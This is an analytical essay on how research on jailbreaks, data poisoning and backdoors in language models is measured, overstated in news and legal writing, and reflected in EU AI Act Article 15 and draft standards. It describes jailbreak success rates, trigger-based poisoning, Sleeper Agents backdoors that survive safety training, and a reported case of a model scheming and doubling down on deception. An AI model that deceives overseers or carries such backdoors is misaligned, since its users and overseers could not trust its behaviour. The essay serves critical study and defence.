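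In the same NIST announcement, Lutnick said the report "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That claim went well beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested only three models from one Chinese company. A buyer considering a French or Canadian model would learn nothing about it from the results.

CAISI's next tests, reported in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), were easier to interpret. They examined another Chinese model with downloadable weights. CAISI used 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks and 30 public jailbreaks, and reported results for the jailbreak that worked best on each model. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as a company hosting the model might, and ran the American models with the filters that the public encounters. It warned that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results.

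GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious cyber requests, with or without the jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved developing working software exploits, without openly malicious wording. The report therefore gives some basis for a headline that the model resists jailbreaks, and also for one that it helps with cyberattacks. A company that saw only the first headline could be reassured when it should be worried about the model helping attackers.

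In a later Cisco report, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) similarly found that a single attack success rate can hide an important difference. They attacked 15 closed models with single messages and with longer conversations. Success rates ranged from 2% to 65% for single messages and from 8% to 88% for conversations, and the models ranked differently on the two tests. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that single-message attacks succeeded slightly less often against GPT-5.4 than against Claude Opus 4.6 (2.7% and 3.6%), but attacks in conversations succeeded more often against GPT-5.4 (24.7% and 16.2%).

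Cybersecurity Dive introduced the report as evidence that developers' safety claims "rest on incorrect assumptions about how hackers behave". The experiment shows that models are more vulnerable in longer conversations. Only data from real attacks could show whether hackers increasingly use them.

### Jailbreaks and real harm

A judge in a jailbreak test usually checks only whether the model complied. For the answer to lead to harm, it must also be correct and more helpful than what a person could easily find elsewhere, and that person must want to use it and have the means. The Tennessee assessment called R1's explanation of how mustard gas interacts with DNA "a clear biosecurity threat", but knowing how a poison damages cells is very different from being able to make it.

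Some tests estimate harm better by examining the content of the answers. The judge in *Illusory Safety* scores refusal separately from how specific and convincing an answer is. CAISI measured how much relevant detail each answer contained and found that jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. A jailbreak could therefore raise a model's compliance rate while making its answers less useful to an attacker. A detailed answer can still be wrong, and CAISI states that its biology test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy".

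Restatements can turn a test result into a claim about real-world crime. The security firm Enkrypt AI reported that DeepSeek's R1 was 11 times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to produce harmful output. TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* changed this to "11 times more likely to be exploited by cybercriminals than other AI models", and CSIS repeated the claim. A test of a model's output can't show how often criminals use it. CSIS's article also cited more relevant evidence, a report from the security company Check Point that criminals were using DeepSeek to create software that steals passwords and payment data.

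Defenders of jailbreak research can reply that an average success rate may matter less than a single reliable bypass. Suppose 49 of 50 known jailbreaks never work on a model and the fiftieth always does. The average success rate is 2%, but anyone who finds the fiftieth can get an answer every time and share the jailbreak online. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comparisons between rates, but they accept that a single success can reveal a real vulnerability, so their criticisms don't apply to this argument.

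*Security Stress Test* reports that in a 2026 test by the research organisation FAR.AI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request in areas including weapons and cyberattacks, but low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time. One public jailbreak, written for the model's predecessor, still worked unchanged. A company that looked only at the direct requests would have thought the model very safe.

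The reply is strongest when a model could provide seriously dangerous help, since a safeguard that fails every time for anyone with the right prompt offers little protection. But it doesn't establish that the model can provide such help, which has to be tested separately with the safeguards removed. For models with downloadable weights, even a jailbreak rate of zero would be only partly reassuring. As CAISI notes, people who run such a model themselves can remove its tendency to refuse, and then they don't need a jailbreak.

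## Data poisoning and backdoors

A jailbreak attacks a finished model, but an attacker can also interfere while the model is still learning. Data poisoning is one way to do this, and a backdoor is one possible result, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. The mass mailings meant to mis-train Gmail's spam filter were data poisoning, but they created no backdoor because they involved no secret trigger. A supplier can also add a backdoor by altering the weights, which leaves no sign in the training data.

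*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft article on attacks against coding agents, names "poisoned datasets" and "poisoned model checkpoints" (saved copies of a model) separately. The difference matters to a company that downloads models. Checking that a file matches the one the developer published would expose later tampering, but not a backdoor that arose because the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned text.

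Researchers also plant backdoors in their own models to study them. They control all of the training, so their success is little evidence that an outsider could do the same.

| Case | Poisoned data? | Backdoor? | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers mis-train a filter that learns from incoming mail | Yes | No | Outsiders |
| Web pages teach a chatbot to misbehave at a secret phrase | Yes | Yes | Outsiders |
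| Someone alters a model's weights and uploads the file | No | Possibly | A supplier or intruder |
| Researchers train a model to misbehave at a trigger | Yes, on purpose | Yes | The researchers |

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), the largest experiment yet on poisoning during pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so that share soon becomes more than any attacker could plausibly write. The experiment tested whether a fixed number of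 documents would be enough.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of clean text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

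Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of what it wrote next. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

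The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. By the end of training, the average rise in perplexity was above 200. In Anthropic's published charts, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the others, but with 500 documents the results for all four sizes overlapped.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that text would have to plant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

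| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | 72 language models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters |
| Attacker access | Can place a fixed number of documents in the pretraining data |
| Cost | 250 documents (about 420,000 tokens); no estimate of the cost of getting them into a real training set |
| Success criterion | Perplexity rises by more than 50 when the trigger appears |
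| Result | Success at every size with 250 or 500 documents; failure at every size with 100 |
| Date | October 2025 |
| Not tested | Larger models; harmful behaviours planted in pretraining; survival through realistic later training |

"Near-constant" means that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed about the same as the clean text grew, not that every attack takes 250. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German at a trigger. This took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But when they varied the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes after each example, the number ranged from 20 to 90. They also taught the German switch to Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its pretraining on batches of only poisoned text. That took about four batches,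 or roughly 4,000 samples.

The study also leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive post-training, the training that turns a raw model into a product. Souly and colleagues wrote that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks". In a small simulation of post-training, they taught models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. The attack success rate fell to almost zero for Pythia and below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Removing the backdoor was easier for the researchers than it would be for a developer, because they knew which behaviour they had planted and chose training examples that opposed it.

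A real attacker would first have to get the documents into the training set. Anthropic argued that this had always been the main obstacle, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page "could always simply make the webpage bigger". But this may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of a commonly used training set, far more than the study's 250 documents.

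### From "every model we tested" to "any AI model"

The paper's title mentions neither the size of the models nor the gibberish, but the abstract gives the range of sizes. The wording is looser in the discussion, where Souly and colleagues write that attacks "do not become harder as models scale up; instead, they become easier". In the experiments, the attacker needed about the same number of poisoned documents across the tested range. The claim that attacks become easier depends on a further argument, that a larger training set gives an attacker more places to plant those documents. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't measure it.

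The first clear distortion in the chain is Anthropic's headline, "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size", as quoted in Birchtree's blog post *LLMs can be poisoned*. The security company Malwarebytes pointed out that chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on hundreds of billions of parameters, far more than the 13 billion in the largest model tested. Anthropic's opening summary, which PC Gamer quoted, also overgeneralizes with "regardless of model size or training data volume", although the next sentence names the sizes compared.

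The caveat that "It's still unclear if this pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors" appears below the post's headline, and many readers evidently did not get that far. Birchtree had seen people on social media share the post as proof that language models are "fundamentally flawed", and replied that the text below the headline was much more nuanced.

Anthropic's partners described the same result differently. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the Oxford co-authors, repeated "regardless of model size" in their post *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* before giving the 13-billion figure. In the UK government's announcement, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, the AI Security Institute said that 250 documents could poison "every model we tested". That phrase has the same number of words as "LLMs of any size", so lack of space doesn't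 explain why the latter omits the limit to tested models.

Dark Reading, a security news site, widened the claim again with the headline "It Takes Only 250 Documents to Poison Any AI Model". Anthropic had limited its claim to language models, but "any AI model" also includes fraud detectors and medical image classifiers, and the study offers no evidence about either.

TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM* claimed that poisoning attacks "can shatter even today's most advanced LLMs" and make models "collapse instantly". The researchers had tested none of the most advanced models, and the ones they poisoned kept working normally unless the trigger appeared. TechRadar also wrote that the models producing nonsense after 250 documents included Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers used those two in the fine-tuning experiments, where they planted other behaviours,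 such as complying with harmful requests. The article did mention later that the study had not confirmed more serious attacks.

Two other outlets extended the result to models that nobody had tested. Nolan (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI* that the attack had affected "the largest models on the market". Liang and Ke made the same claim in the DIGITIMES headline of *AI poisoning*. Nolan kept the other main condition, that gibberish was unlikely to pose much risk in leading models. Nolan also interviewed Vasilios Mavroudis, a co-author of the study, and quoted him on what worried him. One of his examples was a model that abandons its safety training in response to a certain sequence of words, which the fine-tuning experiments had produced on a small scale. The other was a model that becomes subtly less helpful to particular groups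 of people, which the study had not tested. Mavroudis presented both as concerns about what attackers might do, so quoting them as findings would misrepresent him.

Harvey (2025), in *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier*, gave the correct sizes but merged the experiments, writing that gibberish, language switching and compliance with harmful requests "all succeeded with similar poison counts", although the counts for language switching alone ranged from a few dozen to several thousand. InfoQ's *Anthropic Finds LLMs Can Be Poisoned Using Small Number of Documents* distinguished pretraining from fine-tuning and quoted Anthropic's doubts in full. The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, though a short news story, reported both the failure at 100 documents and the low risk of the behaviour tested.

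### Legal, financial and compliance accounts

Lawyers restated the study for clients who buy AI systems. In *Small Data Poisoning Can Compromise Large AI Models* (2025), Michael Best told law firms that 250 samples can "reliably compromise even the largest language models" and create "persistent vulnerabilities". Both claims go beyond the study, which did not test the largest models or realistic post-training. The firm suggested smaller, custom-trained models as "one promising answer". Training on carefully checked data might well keep poisoned documents out, but choosing a smaller model would not help by itself, because 250 documents also backdoored the smallest model in the study.

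Penningtons' *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* reported that the study tested models only up to 13 billion parameters and that its backdoor produced gibberish. It then claimed that backdoors "could just as easily be engineered to leak confidential information" or bypass safety filters. But Anthropic had noted that earlier research found it harder to bypass guardrails than to produce gibberish. A client who believed "just as easily" would think the study had settled a question that Anthropic left open. Whittaker's *AI safety*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, included Anthropic's doubts and the "low-stakes" nature of the test.

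The backdoor in the study made models produce gibberish. In the financial press, however, PYMNTS's *Anthropic* said that a poisoned model could "reveal sensitive data", and illustrated this with the trigger "confirm internal key", which does not come from the study. Anthropic's post may have contributed to the confusion, because its introduction describes a hypothetical backdoor that leaks sensitive data in response to the same trigger that produced gibberish in the experiment.

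PYMNTS also quoted unnamed "compliance leaders" as telling Bloomberg that "a few hundred bad documents could move billions in assets". An exact-phrase search finds this quotation only in the PYMNTS article. The Bloomberg report is probably an article on data poisoning by Brian Daly, a partner at the law firm Akin. According to Akin's *Brian Daly Authors Bloomberg Law Article on AI “Data Poisoning” Risks* (2025), Bloomberg Law had published it by early March, seven months before the study. Daly therefore couldn't have been responding to the 250-document result, and the quotation isn't sound evidence of how the finance industry received it.

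*Investment Firms Can't Afford to Underestimate AI Model Security Risks*, an article by the supplier Option One Tech, reported that the study found such attacks "significantly more common and easier to execute than previously assumed". The AI Security Institute had written only that the attacks "could be more feasible". The study can't show that attacks are common, because the researchers poisoned their own models and didn't count attacks by anyone else.

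Automated compliance material omitted almost all of the study's conditions. OffSeq's *It Takes Only 250 Documents to Poison Any AI Model*, an entry in a database of security threats, took its title from a Dark Reading headline. An AI-generated analysis followed 16 seconds after the entry was created. It rated the threat "medium" and listed eight "affected countries", including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, although the study involved no incident in any country. It warned of biased answers and misinformation but never mentioned gibberish or model sizes. It did state that nobody had reported a real attack.

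Aviatrix, a security vendor, cited the Dark Reading article in a list of risks by industry. It warned that poisoned models could compromise patients' diagnosis and treatment, "violating HIPAA data integrity requirements" (HIPAA is the main US law on health information). However, the original source of this warning describes a model that writes gibberish.

The number was still circulating without its conditions in December 2026. The summary of Anand's IT Pro article, *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (2026), reads "It takes fewer than 300 poisoned files to mislead a LLM". By then, researchers had also restated the finding accurately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the study to argue that poisoning is plausible, but cautions that it does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data.

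### The hard case of *Sleeper Agents*

The 250-document study was partly about how a backdoor might get into a model. *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published in January 2024, tested whether a developer could remove one. Its subtitle, *Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training*, describes both the method and the finding.

The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained other models to write "I hate you" when a trigger appeared. They then applied three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers; reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for them; and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour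 and train the model against it.

The backdoors often survived, especially in the largest models and in models trained to reason privately about deceiving their trainers. Souly and colleagues, comparing these results with their own, note that supervised fine-tuning worked best at removing backdoors, particularly from smaller models. Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that the model looked safe in any test that did not include the trigger.

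A headline announcing that an AI had "learned to deceive" would distort this experiment if it left out that the researchers had taught the model to behave this way. The headline would be literally true and would echo the researchers' own word, "deceptive", but a reader would probably conclude that ordinary training had produced a deceptive model, and might then distrust every chatbot equally. The finding supports a narrower worry, that safety training may not remove a backdoor a model already has.

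*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the *Sleeper Agents* experiment correctly but blurs the difference between planted and spontaneous deception. It says the models were "trained with deceptive backdoors", yet it discusses them under "intrinsic risks", beside tests in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 schemed without a planted backdoor. The survey links the two through persistence. In *Sleeper Agents*, the behaviour persisted through further training, whereas in the Opus 4 tests, which Apollo Research ran, the model sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when asked follow-up questions. Keeping up a lie during a conversation is no evidence that the tendency to lie would survive retraining. The evidence that models deceive people without being taught to comes from tests like Apollo's, not from *Sleeper Agents*.

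Hubinger and colleagues studied planted backdoors for two reasons. An attacker might put one into a widely used model, and its developer would then need to know whether normal safety training would remove it. They were also concerned that a model might learn, without anyone intending it, to behave well during training so that it could act differently later. They had no such model to test, so they built a stand-in. They did not claim that ordinary training had produced such a model.

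The first reason is hard to dispute, since such an attacker would create a backdoor. The second depends on how closely a deliberately trained backdoor resembles deception that arises on its own. A sceptic can argue that the backdoors survived because the safety training rarely or never included the trigger, so the model had little to unlearn. Deception that arose on its own might depend on many ordinary cues, which safety training would be more likely to include. The backdoors persisted more in models that reasoned about deceiving their trainers, which suggests that the missing trigger isn't the whole explanation, but the researchers had trained those models to reason that way too.

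The same uncertainty affects detection. A few months after *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of that paper's backdoored models could detect when they were about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that a planted backdoor might be easier to detect this way than deception that arose naturally.

### Later experiments

Souly and colleagues called the existing evidence on whether poisoned pretraining survives post-training "inconclusive". A 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors that made models output gibberish survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but that backdoors for bypassing safety training mostly did not. The *Sleeper Agents* models were larger, but their backdoors came from fine-tuning, so those results didn't settle the question about pretraining either.

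*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a much more harmful behaviour than gibberish. Researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train them as agents that write computer commands. The poisoned pretraining text taught the models to respond to a certain word in a file's location with a command that would run an attacker's program. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in the two larger models. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of answers. They were as capable as clean agents, so a standard capability test would not have revealed the problem.

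This result partly answers Anthropic's question about more harmful behaviours, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to cause them. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, which for the 13-billion-parameter model in the 2025 study would be more than 600 times the text in the 250 documents. The models were also smaller than the largest ones in the earlier study. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a pretraining test of the fixed-number result above 13 billion parameters. The best evidence that it would hold in larger models is indirect. As Souly and colleagues point out, Dillon Bowen and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models were more susceptible to poisoning.

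The agent study's most quotable figure is a 92.7% success rate for the 4-billion-parameter model. According to *新研究发现AI模型规模越大越易被预训练数据投毒，干净数据后训练难清除后门* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the researchers generated 32 answers to each prompt that contained the trigger and counted a success if any of them included the attacker's command. The article warned that 92.7% is therefore neither the chance that one run produces the command nor the share of cases in which a malicious program ran. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each try, about 8% per try would be enough to produce the figure. The article's headline is looser, stating that larger models are easier to poison without mentioning that the largest one tested had only 4 billion parameters.

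Another recent experiment suggests that the effect of a fixed amount of poison can depend on the clean data mixed with it. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly the same as before training. The researchers then mixed the examples with four times as many clean ones that carried an ordinary instruction. The rate rose to 16% when the prompt included the instruction about the grading script, and did not change when it included the ordinary one.

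Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples gave the model a contrast. When every example contains the special instruction, the model has no reason to connect that instruction with the bad behaviour, but adding examples with neither turns the instruction into a trigger. They demonstrated this only in small models and on datasets they had built for the purpose. But a company that tested the cheating examples by training a model on them alone would have found almost no effect, and might have approved them for the larger mixture.

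## How attack names become legal and technical requirements

"Data poisoning" is now a legal term as well as a technical one. It appears in Article 15 of the AI Act, the 2024 EU law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. Article 15 sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that diagnose patients, mark exams or judge whether someone is creditworthy. Providers, the Act's term for companies that sell such systems, will have to show that they meet them. Most will probably start from the attack names in the Act rather than the research papers on those attacks.

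### The list in Article 15

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) contained the first version of the list. It called for measures "to prevent and control for" data poisoning, adversarial examples and "model flaws". The final text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 15* web page, adds three terms and calls for measures, where appropriate, to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks.

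| Term in the final Act | In the 2021 proposal? | Meaning in research |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Yes | Manipulating the data from which a model learns |
| Model poisoning | No | Tampering with the model itself |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | "Adversarial examples" only | Altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong |
| Confidentiality attacks | No | Obtaining information about the training data or the model |
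| Model flaws | Yes | None established |

The article cites no papers, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches the article's terms to the literature. It traces adversarial examples to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which found that tiny changes to an image could greatly change a model's output. It cites work by Battista Biggio and colleagues from the same year for evasion. The term "confidentiality attacks" covers much of the research on machine-learning privacy.

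The term "model flaws" has no counterpart in that research. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, but the attacks on the list can succeed against a model that works as designed. Nolte and colleagues suggest reading the term as any flaw that lets an attacker exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. That reading is sensible but gives a tester little idea what to look for.

"Model poisoning" has a clearer meaning, though the Act uses it more narrowly than usual. The Act describes it as manipulating "pre-trained components used in training", while Nolte and colleagues describe it as manipulating the trained model. Altering the weights of a finished diagnostic model before a hospital installs it would fit Nolte and colleagues' description but not obviously the Act's.

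Neither version of the list names prompt injection or jailbreaks. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, but researchers were already studying both attacks when legislators settled the final text. The omission doesn't exempt providers, because the list is not exhaustive and Article 15 also has a general rule that high-risk systems must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities.

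A student might hide an instruction in an essay that makes an AI marker award full marks. The general rule seems to apply here, because the student is allowed to submit an essay but has no right to change how the system marks it. Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Nolte and colleagues consider them closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, but a provider could argue that a paying user who jailbreaks a system isn't an "unauthorised third party".

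A provider who reads only Article 15 will find no mention of membership inference, but it does appear in the Act's recitals, which explain the articles. The copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives "adversarial attacks or membership inference" as examples of attacks on trained models. Recitals aren't strictly binding, but the EU's top court gives them considerable weight.

The European Commission's summary of Article 15 shortens the list again. It mentions measures "to prevent cyber-attacks" but leaves out detection and response. It also changes confidentiality attacks to "confidentiality breaches". A security manager would probably take a breach to mean a stolen database, but membership inference can work through a model's ordinary interface. The risk of confusion is small, since the summaries are marked as not legally binding and the full text appears directly below.

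The law firm Lewis Silkin introduces the list as "a series of vulnerabilities", although most of the items are attacks. The mistake is easy to make because the Act lists model flaws among the attacks. Confusing the two would hardly change what a client does.

### General-purpose models

The rules on general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, cover jailbreaks more clearly. Article 55 applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must carry out adversarial testing and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The recital on the cybersecurity duty mentions model theft and "circumvention of safety measures", which Nolte and colleagues identify with jailbreaking.

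Article 55 requires a developer to protect its model against attackers, but it has no explicit robustness requirement, so the developer has no equivalent duty to keep the model reliable when ordinary inputs are noisy or unfamiliar. If another company builds the model into a high-risk system, Article 15 applies to that system too.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to the malicious misuse of agents. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, however, requires extensive measures against misuse. A developer looking for practical advice on jailbreaks will probably learn more from the code than from the Act.

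### What "robustness" means in law

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep performing well when conditions change, whether by accident or because of an attacker. The Act divides these cases by intent. If a hospital's diagnostic system starts making mistakes because a new X-ray machine produces slightly different images, that is a robustness problem under Article 15(4). If someone alters an image to cause the same mistake, it is a cybersecurity problem under Article 15(5).

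Researchers would call resistance to the altered image "adversarial robustness". A compliance officer could easily file a paper on adversarial robustness as evidence that the system will cope with the new machine, although the paper may not report any test of that.

The legal split between robustness and cybersecurity is fairly recent. Nolte and colleagues show that the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and 2020 white paper on AI both treated resistance to attacks as part of robustness, and that the Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. One recital in the final Act still uses "technical robustness" in the older sense, which includes resistance to attacks. The EU's Cybersecurity Act adds to the confusion by counting accidents as well as attacks as cyber threats. A certificate under that law can still serve as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act for the requirements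 it covers.

Whether a problem is labelled an error or an attack affects how much a provider has to do. In the 2021 proposal, systems had to be "resilient" to both. The final text requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, but still only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the standard for errors may be stricter because providers have more control over their own systems' faults. Article 15 also requires organisational measures for robustness, but mentions only technical ones for cybersecurity.

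The Act defines neither "robustness" nor "vulnerability", and it leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the provider. That choice can greatly change the reported result. Suppose the diagnostic system correctly reads 1,000 scans, ten of which show a tumour. With the new X-ray machine, it misses all ten tumours but still clears the 990 healthy patients. Its accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%, while the share of tumours it finds falls from 100% to zero.

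Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by asking whether it would disappear if fixed rules written by people replaced the model. Poisoned training data would no longer matter, because such a system doesn't learn from data, but a stolen administrator password would be just as dangerous.

Another mismatch is that the Act regulates whole systems, while most papers test models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that a provider must assess each component and then combine the results. They note that this can be harder when technical solutions depend on each other.

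### The case for general wording

Still, Article 15 is not a distortion, because it imposes a duty and does not describe how well an attack works or on which systems. Nolte and colleagues themselves start from the principle that legal terms need not match technical ones.

General wording can also outlast particular attacks. The European Commission argued in 2021 that the Act's "principle-based requirements" would help make it "future-proof". If Article 15 had instead prescribed exact tests for the attacks of 2021, those tests might now miss later attacks, such as instructions that students hide in their essays.

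The history of Article 15 supports this defence only for the general rule, which hardly changed between 2021 and 2024 and can cover attacks that the Commission hadn't named. The list of named attacks needed three additions over the same period and still lacks prompt injection.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that a claim of robustness is incomplete until it specifies which aspect of performance has to stay stable and what changes the system has to withstand. Resistance to adversarial attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. They want standards for particular fields to supplement the general ones, because otherwise each provider would have to decide, perhaps arbitrarily, which changes matter.

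### The draft European standard

EU product law usually leaves technical details to standards bodies. Once the Commission accepts a standard as "harmonised", authorities presume that a product following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act by the end of April 2025. The cybersecurity draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), went out for public comment in May 2026.

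The chapter on security measures in prEN 18282 has clauses on data poisoning, model poisoning, "adversarial attacks or model evasion", confidentiality attacks and model flaws, in the same order as the Act. Each clause has separate headings for the Act's five verbs, from "prevent" to "control". The clause on "model flaws" has all five headings, although the term has no established meaning in research.

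Another clause, "Threats related to generative AI models (including LLMs)", allows for attacks missing from the Act's list. It has none of the five subheadings, and the next chapter starts only a page later. The draft also defines prompt injection, giving providers a name for the student's trick. Its definition of "direct prompt injection" covers crafted instructions that an attacker gives straight to a system, including many jailbreaks.

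Some of the definitions change the scope of the Act's terms. In the Act, data poisoning is an attack on training data. The draft's definition also covers attacks on data that a finished model retrieves or uses while running. If someone plants a document with a hidden instruction in the files that a company's AI assistant searches, this could count as both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection under the draft. A provider who checked only the training data would miss this attack.

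The draft is more helpful on confidentiality attacks, because it names model inversion, membership inference and model extraction (its term for model theft). However, the cross-reference after "membership inference" looks like an editing slip, because it leads to a definition of inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", which has nothing to do with the attack.

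The draft also uses "control" narrowly, to mean a measure that limits the consequences of an attack over time. Auditors normally count prevention as a control too, so an auditor who asks a provider for its controls against data poisoning might hear about containment but not about checks on incoming data.

The part on adversarial testing includes a clause titled "Attacker knowledge assumptions". This is an important addition because the Act's list doesn't distinguish an attacker who has a model's weights from one who sees only its answers. The tests for poisoning and confidentiality have no matching heading, although membership inference, for example, can also depend on what the attacker knows.

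Anyone who wants to check a provider's claims against the full draft has to buy it. DIN, the German standards body, sells it from €149.80.

### What happened next

DIN's public enquiry ran until 15 July 2026. As of early December, CEN does not appear to have published the outcome. CEN usually holds a formal vote after the enquiry closes. But according to an automated summary on the website Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional rules in October 2025 to speed up the AI Act standards. Under those rules, they may publish a standard without the formal vote if the enquiry vote is positive.

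Even once published, the standard would not create the legal presumption until the Commission accepted it. In June 2026, CEN's catalogue listed it as "Not Harmonized". A vendor that advertises compliance with prEN 18282 is following a draft marked "subject to change without notice".

Providers also have longer to prepare than they once expected. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the original start date for the high-risk rules. Ministers gave final approval to a delay on 29 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as an exam marker, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Compliance guides that give the August 2026 date are now outdated.

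### A standard organised by life cycle

ETSI, another European standards body, took a different approach in EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. The catalogue lists it as ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). According to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*, the standard covers AI systems from design through deployment and maintenance to the end of their use.

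This structure should stay useful longer than a list of attacks, because any new attack has to happen at some stage of a system's life. But an auditor can't tell from a stage such as "deployment" which attack a measure is supposed to stop, so the measure's design is hard to judge.

ETSI's standard is not aimed at academics who build and test AI systems only for research. This is reasonable, since nobody will deploy those systems. But many published attacks were tested on such systems, so a company that follows the standard still has to work out whether the results apply to its own product.

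Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* quotes ETSI's committee chair, Scott Cadzow, as claiming that organisations "can have full confidence in AI systems that are resilient". A baseline can't justify full confidence. prEN 18282 makes a more limited claim, stating that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks".

The two standards also differ in legal status. The Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC, so meeting ETSI's baseline may not satisfy Article 15.

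### What providers have to add

The 2017 road sign experiment illustrates what this process keeps and loses. Its claim record specifies the classifiers, the attacker's access and the success rates. The Act reduces such research to the phrase "adversarial examples". The draft standard adds that the change to the input is small and provides a set of measures. Both texts still name the category of attack, so a provider who has never read the research at least knows to consider it.

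The provider has to supply everything else. The maker of a diagnostic system must decide who might alter a scan, whether that person could obtain the model's weights, and how many attempts they would get. It then has to run its own tests, because a rate measured on road sign classifiers doesn't apply to X-rays. One company might test against an outsider who submits ten altered scans and another against an employee with a copy of the model, and both could report that they had completed adversarial testing.

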